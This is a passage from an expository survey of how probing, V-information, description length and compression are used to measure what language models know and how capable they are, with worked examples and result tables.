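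Changing the input gives more informative results. When Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words of each SNLI example, the information BERT could use fell by less than 0.1 bits from a total of more than 1, so the task hardly tests whether a model understands word order. The second sentence alone provided over half a bit, even though judging whether it follows from the first requires reading both. Zhang and colleagues turned questions like these into ten standard tests for datasets, including datasets in which people choose the better of two responses. They found that a difference in length between the responses often helps predict the choice. For answers longer than a single label, they average over the answer's tokens, so their figures are in bits per token and aren't directly comparable with bits per label.

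### What a system makes easier to predict

All these figures describe datasets. Hewitt connects V-information to knowledge by proposing that a system knows exactly those things it makes easier to predict.

Hewitt argues for this view with an example about prime numbers that he traces to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose someone describes one prime as $2^k - 1$ for a particular $k$, and another as the next prime after that one. Each description picks out exactly one number. Hewitt feels that he knows the first prime but not the second, because $2^k - 1$ is quick to write out, while finding the next prime may take an extremely long search. He wouldn't feel the same lack of knowledge about "the next even number", which is just as easy to write out as $2^k - 1$. He concludes that a description gives us more knowledge the less work we have to do before we can use it. By this standard,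 the box that answers logic puzzles in "bleps" and "frens" gives us knowledge, since we only have to translate two words, while the box that outputs serial numbers leaves us all the work.

Hewitt considers the objection that a network may never use the information a probe finds in it. He replies that people increasingly adapt networks or build them into larger systems, so what someone could extract matters even if the original network ignores it. This is a good reason to study extraction, but it doesn't show that the network itself knows anything. Hewitt more or less accepts this, since he allows that one could say the same of a book.

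The other objection is that a network would seem to learn something whenever researchers invent a better way to extract information from it. Hewitt suggests that the better method existed before anyone thought of it, so every successful extraction gives a lower bound on what the network knows. On this view, a failed extraction doesn't show that the network lacks the knowledge.

The thesis requires a comparison, because "easier" has to mean easier than something else. Researchers used to probe a representation and a baseline, such as context-free word vectors, and subtract the baseline's score from the representation's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can badly understate what the representation adds. In their four-word example, the representation marks a word's part of speech only when the word is used in an unusual way. A probe gets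 three words right using the baseline and only one using the representation, so subtraction gives −50 percentage points. But a probe that sees both gets all four right, because the representation supplies exactly what the baseline lacks.

Conditional probing therefore compares a probe that sees both the baseline $B$ and the representation $R$ with a probe that sees only the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R).$$

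In the four-word example this comes to +25 points. Hewitt and colleagues used the method to test the explanation that Hewitt and Liang had given for the difference between ELMo's two layers, namely that word identity is easier to read from the first. They used linear probes and took ELMo's context-free input layer as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
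|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (finer tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning on the input layer removes at least half of the gap between the layers, so Hewitt and Liang's explanation was largely right. The remaining gap is only 0.01 or 0.02 bits, and errors in the table can apparently be about that large. For sentiment in layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.01 bits lower than the subtracted one, which is impossible in theory because a probe given both inputs can always make its predictions without the baseline. Zhang and colleagues treat anything below 0.01 bits as zero for similar reasons.

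The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT. When measured by subtraction, information about part of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the context-dependent part of this information lasts much deeper into the network, and that the input layer already provided most of what fades. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods led to the same conclusions.

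In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a baseline isn't enough, because a score can fall when the data become less informative as well as when the representation gets worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, which the input doesn't state directly. Garg probed the models for a quantity that depends on this variation, then changed the data to make the variation harder to infer. The gain from conditional probing roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31 in $R^2$, but so did the most that the same linear methods could gain from the full input, which fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The models were still recovering about 95% of the available gain, although the lower score alone would suggest that they knew less.

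Researchers can't attribute a drop in usable information between two datasets to the model without measuring how much information was available in each. Garg could calculate this amount exactly in simulations, but researchers can only estimate it for ordinary text, and an estimate that is too low makes the model look better than it is. Garg also compared the results of four well-known probing studies of language models with what simple features of the input text could predict. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

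### When a language model is the observer

In probing, the researcher chooses an observer to read the model's representation. Recent studies often use a language model as the observer rather than as the source of the representation. In those studies, V can be anything from a single fixed predictor to every network with a given architecture.

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, measure how well each layer of a model represents an answer given in the prompt. They apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into next-token probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. This step is the only predictor in V, so they don't train a probe or search for the best predictor. The score measures how well the model's own output step can predict the answer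 from a layer. A layer that holds the answer in some other format gets a low score, even though a trained probe might read it easily.

In Llama models, Yuan and colleagues found more usable information about the answer in some middle layers than in the last one. They checked this by having the model answer directly from its best middle layer. On questions about a supplied passage, this raised Llama2-7B's score from 54 to 71. The improvement came from passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training or covered things it hadn't learned. When the passage matched what the model had learned, the score fell from 91 to 87. This is good evidence that the model had the passage's answer in usable form and then lost some of it on the way to the output.

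*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a somewhat larger role. It replaces the two fine-tuned copies that PVI requires with two prompts to one unchanged model. One prompt contains a few worked examples and the new input, and the other contains the same labels with the inputs left blank. The in-context PVI is the difference between the correct label's log-probabilities under the two prompts. This makes the method practical for models too large to fine-tune, and V becomes whatever one frozen model does with these prompts.

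GPT-3 correctly answered 99.7% of the highest-scoring fifth of SNLI examples and none of the lowest-scoring fifth. Some gap is expected, because the score uses the same probability that determines the model's answer. The correlation between scores from different sets of worked examples averaged 0.55 and was below 0.3 in 23% of cases.

The in-context scores can also have a negative average, whereas the average of real PVI, which is V-information, can't be negative. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, GPT-3's correct answers averaged 1.2 bits and its incorrect ones −7.7. At 72% accuracy, the overall average is about −1.3 bits, probably because a few worked examples don't teach a frozen model to ignore an unhelpful input or to match the true frequency of each label. In-context PVI is useful for ranking examples by difficulty, which is mostly how Lu and colleagues use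 it, but its values aren't reliable as amounts of information.

Fine-tuning is still the standard method when researchers want the actual amounts of usable information. Frey and Ethayarajh used it to study whether online shops have begun to adapt to AI agents. They had GPT-5-mini select or pass over listings from Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, and measured how many bits a listing's text provides about that decision. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5-mini, so they used fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B as V. Listings from before the release of ChatGPT provided 0.645 bits out of a possible 1, and later ones provided 0.143 bits more. Rewriting old listings with GPT-5-mini added only 0.018 bits, so a machine-written style doesn't explain the rise.

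The rise means that the decisions became easier to predict from the text, which could be because good listings became easier to select or bad ones easier to reject. The figure describes the listings and the decisions and doesn't measure what GPT-5-mini or Llama knows. *The Gray Area* (2026) likewise uses PVI to rate the difficulty of disputed moderation decisions on Reddit, not to measure a model's knowledge.

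Fine-tuning also makes it hard to credit the result to what a model learned in its original training. If fine-tuning can change every weight, V contains every function that a network of that design can express, whether the weights start from earlier training or from random numbers. Under the definition, a dataset therefore has exactly as much V-information for a trained BERT as for an untrained one. In practice the untrained network would do much worse because it would need far more examples to find a good predictor, but the definition does not account for how hard the predictor is to find.

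Probes on a frozen representation avoid part of this problem, since earlier training has already changed the representation. But as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, V-information doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs to learn the mapping from a representation to a property. A linear probe might learn parts of speech from a hundred labelled words with one representation and need a hundred thousand with another, but both representations get the same score if the finished probes are equally good.

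## The view that knowledge shows in how short a description becomes

A measure that included how hard it is to find a good predictor would separate those two representations. The minimum description length principle leads to such a measure. According to *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), someone choosing between theories of some data should add the length of each theory to the length of the data when described with that theory's help, both in bits. The best theory has the smallest total, so extra detail is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the theory. Unlike mutual information, the principle applies to a particular dataset and doesn't assume that a true distribution produced it.

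In probing, the labels are the data and the probe is the theory. On this view, a representation holds knowledge of a property to the extent that it allows a short description of the labels, counting the length of the probe's own description.

### Sending labels from Alice to Bob

Voita and Titov explain the measure with a story. Alice has $n$ representations and the correct label for each. Bob has the representations but not the labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are $K$ possible labels and she uses the uniform code, which treats them as equally likely, she needs $n\log_2 K$ bits. If she and Bob already share a predictor, she needs only as many bits as the predictor's total log loss on the labels.

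But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so she has to send it as well or give him a way to rebuild it. If the bits this takes didn't count, she could train a huge probe that had memorised every label and claim to have sent the labels in almost no bits.

The most direct method is a two-part code. Alice sends the probe's weights $\theta$, then sends the labels using the probe:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

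In the example of Hewitt's boxes, suppose Alice wants to send Bob the settings of 1,000 variables, each as likely to be true as false. If Bob has the "bleps" and "frens", she needs only 1 bit to tell him which word means "true". If he has only serial numbers and can't solve the puzzles himself, the predictor she sends has to be a table of all the settings, which takes about 1,000 bits, as many as sending the settings directly.

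Sending a neural network's weights this way is very wasteful. One of Voita and Titov's probes starts with about two million weights. At 32 bits each, they would take 66 million bits, while a uniform code for all 950,000 labels in the experiment takes about 5.2 million.

The variational code reduces this cost by sending each weight only as precisely as necessary. Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for the rest. The length is

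$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is a bell curve of width 1 centred on zero. A weight whose value makes no difference can keep that distribution, and then it adds nothing to the description length. A weight that training has narrowed to a bell curve of width 0.01 centred on 1 adds 6.6 bits.

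The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting point and the training procedure.

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Both of them train a probe on that block. Because they follow the same procedure, they get identical probes.
3. Alice sends the next block using the probe's probabilities.
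4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at labels $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, the length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)}.$$

At the end, Bob has the trained probe as well as the labels. Donoway and colleagues point out that this can save many bits when the model is large, since sending its weights directly might take billions.

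### Eight labels

In the smallest version of the online code, each block is a single label. Suppose there are eight yes-or-no labels, and the learner gives the correct ones the following probabilities just before seeing them:

| Label | Probability of the correct answer | Cost in bits | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 2.51 |
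| 4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.84 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 2.99 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.14 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 3.21 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 3.29 |

The total is about 3.3 bits, compared with 8 for the uniform code. Most of it comes from the first two labels, when the learner is still guessing.

A slower learner might guess on the first five labels and then give the correct answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. It ends up just as confident, so a test of the two finished predictors might show no difference, but the slower learner's code is 5.7 bits long. The online code is shorter for a learner that needs fewer examples, because each label sent before the learner has found the pattern takes nearly a full bit.

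Voita and Titov also split the total into bits for the data and bits for the model. If the finished predictor gives each of the eight correct labels a probability of 0.95, someone who already had it would need 0.6 bits to encode the labels. The remaining 2.7 bits are for the model, and come from having to find the predictor. For the slower learner, this part is 5.1 bits.

Memorising doesn't help with purely random labels, because the learner has to predict each one before seeing it. On average, it can't do better than 1 bit per label.

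### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested these codes on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's random control tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free input layer. Each cell of the table lists the figure for real parts of speech first, then the one for control tags. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
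|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on meaningless tags than on real ones, but the online code for the meaningless tags is 75% longer. At layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the code for the meaningless tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real ones.

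Voita and Titov call the code length right at layer 0 and the accuracy wrong, which is too harsh on accuracy. Control tags never depend on context, as Pimentel and colleagues pointed out, so the finished probe unsurprisingly does better on them at layer 0. But accuracy doesn't measure how much the probe had to learn first. Words with similar vectors often share a real part of speech, so a probe can apply what it learned from some words to others, but control tags are random, so it has to learn them one word at a time.

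The variational code gives more direct evidence of this, because Voita and Titov's training method for it removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 units in one hidden layer and 35 in the other, while the probe for control tags kept 272 and 260.

The control codes also get longer from layer to layer, as one would expect from Hewitt and Liang's explanation about word identity. But selectivity was higher at layer 2, whereas the code for real tags is shorter at layer 1. If word identity makes tags easy to predict, it shortens the code, and code length doesn't correct for this, so a researcher who wants to know what context adds still needs a baseline.

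Code length is more useful for comparing a trained network with an untrained one, which mutual information can't do. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the input layer with random ones and probed for seven properties. When the probe predicted types of phrase, such as noun phrases, its accuracy was 86.4% on layer 1 of the trained model and 77.6% on layer 1 of the random version. The online code was 570 kilobits long for the trained layer, 1,081 for the random one and 1,149 for the input layer alone. By this measure the random layers contributed almost nothing, although an accuracy of 77.6% might look respectable.

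The online code was shorter for the trained model than for the random network on all seven properties. The variational code was also shorter for the trained model, with one exception. For judging whether two expressions refer to the same thing, it was slightly shorter for the second layer of the random network, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8 for the trained model.

### How stable the results are

Probing results often depend on arbitrary choices, so Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with ten probes that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the probes were more accurate on the control tags and two were more accurate on the real tags. All ten gave a shorter online code for the real tags.

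The order of the code lengths was more stable than the lengths themselves. At layer 0, the lengths ranged from 163 to 173 kilobits for real tags, but from 275 to 438 kilobits for random control tags. We can safely conclude from these experiments that the control tags need a longer code, but the figure of 75% longer holds only for one particular probe.

They also trained the standard probe from five random starting points. On real tags, layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 from one starting point (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate from another (97.38% against 97.48%). The code lengths for the two layers remained clearly different. With 950,000 labels, small differences in how quickly a probe learns add up to thousands of bits, while nearly all the probes reach about the same accuracy.

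The variational and online codes mostly agree here, which is reassuring because they measure a probe's complexity in such different ways. Voita and Titov found the agreement surprising, since Blier and Ollivier had reported in 2018 that variational codes compressed image labels much less well than online ones. The online code is easier to use because it only needs an ordinary probe trained on larger and larger parts of the data.

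### What description length adds to V-information

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the expected length of a two-part code as a fixed cost for the predictor plus a cost that grows with the number of labels, $N$. If the predictor is the best one in the family $\mathcal{V}$, the cost per label is the conditional V-entropy:

$$L \approx \underbrace{C}_{\text{finding the predictor}} + \;N \cdot H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

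V-information depends only on the second term, the bits needed to encode the labels once the probe is known. Suppose two representations both allow a linear probe to predict evenly split yes-or-no labels at 0.1 bits each, so their V-information is 0.9 bits. If specifying the probe takes 50 bits with the first representation and 600 with the second, sending 1,000 labels takes 150 bits with the first and 700 with the second. The difference per label shrinks as the dataset grows, which is one reason for variants such as surplus description length.

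The fixed length of a predictor's description also affects which predictor is best. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits to encode per label, while a more accurate rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The crude rule gives the shorter total below 3,000 labels, and the accurate one gives the shorter total above that. Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks switch in the same way. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and gave each image a colour and a watermark that also helped predict the answer. As the training data grew, the networks moved between these cues in the order predicted from the code lengths.

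This is evidence that description length is related to what real networks learn, at least in a simple artificial task. It also shows that a short code is limited evidence of knowledge. Predicting a digit's label from its colour takes only a short code, but a network that relies on colour will fail when the colours change.

Researchers disagree more about how to interpret the extra bits in an online code than about its total length. Alice uses every bit to encode a label, so no part of the message describes the weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) follow Voita and Titov in subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels under the final model from the online total. They prove that, on average, this difference is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, using a code suited to the weights that the training procedure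 tends to produce. The result assumes that the final model fits its training labels almost perfectly. In experiments on two standard image datasets, the difference also correlated above 0.9 with how much worse networks did on new images than on their training images. Excess description length instead subtracts the number of bits needed to encode new labels.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put the length of the predictor into the definition of information itself. Their observer may use any program $P$ that runs within a time limit $T$, and chooses the one with the smallest total:

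$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

Finzi and colleagues call the length of the chosen program, $|P^*|$, the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that such an observer can extract, and the other term measures what remains unpredictable. They prove that for the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, almost all the bits are in the unpredictable part and almost none are in the program, because no fast program can find the pattern. Xu and colleagues also limit the observer, but they let it pick the best predictor in the family without counting the predictor's length.

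One way to estimate epiplexity is to add up the gap between a model's loss during training and its final loss. This sum is the model part of an online code. A stricter method trains one model on data generated by another and adds up the differences between their predictions. The online estimate was typically larger, but the two correlated well across datasets, so the model part of an online code is more trustworthy for ranking datasets than as an absolute number of bits.

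The length of an online code also depends on how the learner trains. Donoway and colleagues note that a higher learning rate can produce a better final model and still give a longer code, because the learner's early predictions are worse. The observer in V-information is a set of predictors, and an online code adds a method for searching through that set.

### Current uses

Recent studies mostly use these probes to make comparisons. Larger datasets need longer codes, so researchers usually report a ratio instead of the raw length. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform code's length by the online code's length, which allows comparisons between languages with different numbers of speech sounds. The eight-label example would have a ratio of 2.4. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description length to measure how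 much effort it takes to extract gender information.

In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) report the share of the uniform code that the probe saves, which is 59% in the eight-label example. They probed a small version of Chronos, Amazon's forecasting model, which adapts a language model's design to numerical series. They fed it pure waves and found that its internal layers preserve information about frequency. As a control, they gave every example its own random label. This is a stricter test than random tags for words because nothing repeats, so a probe shouldn't be able to save any bits.

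Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied an online code to five language models with up to seven billion weights. They gave the models passages that contradicted what they had learned, such as one placing the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. A model might answer from the passage or from memory. Several methods are meant to explain such answers by scoring how much each word mattered. Sun and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the model had used the passage, given the five highest scores in the passage, and measured the bits the probe needed per answer. They also estimated mutual information, but worried that this estimate could overfit because it doesn't penalize complexity.

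The two measures showed similar trends. Scores from masking one word at a time typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about where the answer came from, by the mutual information estimate. Two widely used methods, one based on gradients and one on the model's attention, removed only about 9%. These low figures apply to the explanations, since the probe saw five scores and none of the model's internal activations. The models may well have represented the source of their answers in a form that a probe on those activations could read easily.

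## The view that compression measures ability and stored facts

Voita and Titov measured how many bits it takes to send labels chosen by a researcher. Researchers can also count bits for ordinary text, without labels or a probe. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so anyone with a copy of the model can use it to compress a text and recover it exactly. Some researchers treat the amount of compression as a measure of the model's general ability. Others use bits to count the facts stored in its weights.

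### How a language model compresses text

The usual method, arithmetic coding, turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. Say a model gives the words in "the cat sat" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as it reaches them.

1. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. "The" gets the part from 0 to 0.5.
2. The sender divides that part among all possible second tokens. "Cat" gets a quarter of it, from 0.125 to 0.25.
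3. "Sat" gets an eighth of what is left, from 0.125 to 0.140625.
4. This last part is 1/64 wide. It contains exactly the numbers whose binary digits begin 001000, so the sender transmits those six digits.

The receiver runs the same model, divides the range in the same way, and sees which part the number falls in at each step. The three log losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which add up to six, the number of digits sent. For a text of any length, the code is at most one or two bits longer than the total log loss, apart from tiny rounding errors. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train language models to minimise this same loss.

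### Why compression might measure intelligence

The link between compression and intelligence is older than today's language models. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI. To choose well, an agent has to predict the results of its actions. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A short program that reproduces the observations is a compressed version of them, so such an agent understands its surroundings to the extent that it can compress what it has seen.

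No computer could run AIXI, but people can compete at compression. In 2006 Hutter launched a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, and he later enlarged the sample to one gigabyte. The size of the program that unpacks the file counts towards the total, so entrants can't gain by hiding the text inside it.

Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that can predict the criminal's name when it is revealed near the end of a murder mystery must have used the evidence to work out who did it.

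The example supports the idea that good prediction can require reasoning, but it also shows a problem with using total code length as a score. If there are eight equally likely suspects, solving the murder saves 3 bits. At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 300,000 bits, so the solution shortens the code by one part in 100,000. A model could save more bits by predicting punctuation slightly better. Reasoning does shorten the code, but the number of bits it saves has little to do with how difficult or important the reasoning was.

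Hutter's argument also covers only half of what AIXI does. AIXI has to choose actions as well as predict their results, and compression tests only the prediction.

### Compression and benchmark scores

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested large models as general-purpose compressors. Their largest, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-weight Chinchilla, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, while gzip, a standard compression program, reached 32%. They also gave the model images and speech converted into text characters. Although Chinchilla had trained mostly on text, it compressed image patches to 43.4% of their size, against 58.5% for the PNG format, and speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

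These figures leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so including it makes the compressed Wikipedia sample about 140 times larger than the original. Under the rules of Hutter's prize, Chinchilla would do much worse than gzip. It saves space overall only if someone compresses enough text to offset the model's size.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared how well about 30 public models compress text with their scores on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area they collected matching text, such as computer code for the programming benchmarks, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress it. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. In each area, average benchmark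 score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of about −0.95.

This is strong evidence that compression can rank models of the kind tested, but weaker evidence that compression and ability are the same thing. Larger models with more training data usually do better on both measures, which would produce a high correlation even if neither depended on the other. Yuan and colleagues note that the relation weakens when the text differs too much from the subject of the benchmarks.

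Yuan and colleagues adapted compression into a score of efficiency, called information capacity, which they measured for 52 models on five collections of text. For the mixed collection the formula is

$$\text{information capacity} = \frac{S - L - 24}{\log_2 F}.$$

Here $S$ is the average size of a token's text in bits before compression, $L$ is the average number of bits the model needs to encode a token, and $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per token. Yuan and colleagues chose the constant 24 so that models of different sizes in the same series would get nearly the same score.

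That property makes the score useful for planning. From the results of a model with half a billion weights, they predicted the loss of a model in the same series with 72 billion weights to within 0.5%. Comparisons between series are much less convincing, as three of their models illustrate:

| Model | Text per token (bits) | Code per token (bits) | Compressed size | Information capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
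| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.84 | 2.82 | 8.6% | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.80 | 2.87 | 8.5% | 0.205 |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.82 | 3.03 | 8.7% | 0.229 |

The three models compress text almost equally well. GLM-4-9B compresses slightly worse than the other two and uses about 10% more computation than Llama for the same amount of text, but its score is 29% higher. This is because its tokenizer splits text into longer tokens, and the formula counts savings per token instead of per character.

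Yuan and colleagues report a correlation above 0.98 between the score and token length, and conclude that the tokenizer is the main factor in a model's efficiency. The formula makes this correlation almost inevitable. Subtracting the constant leaves only about 6 to 8 bits in the numerator for these models. Tokenizers in the study differ by up to 2.6 bits per token, while the code lengths of models with seven or eight billion weights differ by only a third of a bit. Using bits per character, as Huang and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

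### What happens after instruction tuning

To build a language model, developers usually train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Huang and colleagues found a relation between compression and ability in base models, but this relation no longer holds after fine-tuning.

Yuan and colleagues found that this further training makes models worse at compressing plain text. For Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion weights, information capacity fell from 0.176 to 0.160, which corresponds to about 0.6 more bits per token. The tuned model compresses text to about 9.7% of its original size, slightly worse than a Qwen3 base model with only 1.7 billion weights. This doesn't mean the smaller model is a more capable assistant. The tuned model has learned to give high probabilities to the words of a helpful answer, which often differ from the next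 words of a web page.

A model's own answers also have a code length, but the average may be a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Diagnosing LLMs via Information Spectrum Analysis*, Tachioka (2026) looked at the whole distribution instead. Models answered questions in Japanese, and Tachioka used each model's own probabilities to calculate the average bits per token in each answer. The code lengths of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily, but the answers with the longest codes were mostly wrong.

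An earlier paper in Japanese, Tachioka (2026), *情報スペクトル理論に基づく大規模言語モデルの生成挙動解析*, compares how well the average code length and the width of the code-length distribution, from its 1st to its 99th percentile, predict accuracy under different conditions, after accounting for the randomness of the model's word choices and any extra information in the prompt. For the base version of Swallow-8B, the average explained 35% of the remaining variation in accuracy and the width explained 22%. For the instruction-tuned version, the average explained none and the width explained 43%. For Qwen3-8B, the average explained 11% and the width explained 22%.

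The study covers only three models with about eight billion weights each, so the exact percentages may not hold for others. It also measures how well a model predicts its own answers, whereas Huang and colleagues measured how well models predict text written by others. A low average on Tachioka's measure may only mean that the model is confident. Still, the result fits the problem with the murder mystery, since an average over many easy tokens can hide a few hard ones, where mistakes are more likely.

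### Chollet's objection

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In his view, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns its experience and prior knowledge into new skills. A person who has played a hundred games of chess may be a better learner than a program that has played millions, even if the program wins.

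Compression scores are open to this objection. Yuan and colleagues include versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, saved at different points in its training. It compressed their mixed text to 3.29 bits per token after training on half a trillion tokens, and to 2.74 after three trillion. Its design and learning method stayed the same. If compression measured intelligence in Chollet's sense, training on more text could not by itself have improved the score so much.

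Supporters of compression can reply by using a measure that accounts for learning, such as an online code, which is longer for a system that needs more examples. Hutter's prize similarly counts knowledge built into the program against the score. These rules make it harder to get a good score just by adding training data or built-in knowledge, and the online code measures something close to Chollet's notion of efficiency.

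The reply works better for learners than for finished models. Someone who downloads a model's weights can measure how well the model compresses new text, but can't reconstruct the online code without the training data and a record of the training run. Even with that record, the code covers learning from one body of data, but Chollet is interested in how well a system learns tasks its developers didn't anticipate.

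Huang and colleagues avoid the dispute by using average benchmark scores as their working definition of intelligence. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what a model can do today. For example, an evaluator worried about a dangerous skill has little reason to care whether the developers produced it by training on a lot of data. Chollet's objection is a good reason not to call the score intelligence, but it doesn't make the score a worse measure of ability.

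### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to measure how much a model can learn from a given dataset, which matters if skill comes largely from data. Epiplexity is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a limit on computation. The bits that this program can't predict count as randomness.

Nobody can search every program, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks:

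1. They fix a budget of computation that has to cover both training a network and running it on the data.
2. They train networks of different sizes on different amounts of data within that budget.
3. For each network, they estimate how many bits it absorbed in training and add the bits it needs to encode the data.
4. They keep the network with the smallest total, and its two parts are the estimates.

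The quick estimate for the third step comes from the losses during training. If a network trains on a billion tokens and its loss averages half a bit per token above its final loss, the estimate is 500 million bits. This isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because it subtracts one upper limit from another. The stricter method, which uses data generated by another network, avoids this problem but typically takes 2 to 10 times as long.

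The budget in the first step includes the work of finding a good predictor, which V-information ignores.

An experiment with cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule, shows how the measure separates structure from randomness. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models learned quickly, so the data had little structure and little randomness. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and almost all the bits counted as random. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated structure was high. All three rules are equally short to write down, so an observer with unlimited computation would find little to learn in any of them.

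Real data differ in the same way. Among web text, chess games and small images, the images had the most total information but the least structure, since over 99% of their bits were unpredictable detail. Web text had the most structure, which may partly explain why training on text helps with so many other tasks.

In another test, Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders. Putting the final position before the moves made the data harder to predict but also raised its epiplexity. Models trained on this order did about as well on chess puzzles as models trained on the other, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. They were worse by the usual standard of compression, since their data took more bits to encode, even though they had learned something more useful.

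Epiplexity is a property of a dataset and a budget, not of a particular trained model, so it does not provide the score of knowledge that compression fails to provide. It is defined using the best program within the budget, which may not be the model that someone has downloaded. A larger dataset also usually has higher epiplexity, whoever trains on it.

A higher epiplexity doesn't necessarily mean that an observer is better or has learned more. When Finzi and colleagues increased the budget for rule 54, epiplexity first rose and then dropped sharply. At small budgets, the best models had to learn many patterns that served as shortcuts. Above a certain budget, the best approach was to work through the steps one by one, probably by applying the simple rule itself, which left less structure to store.

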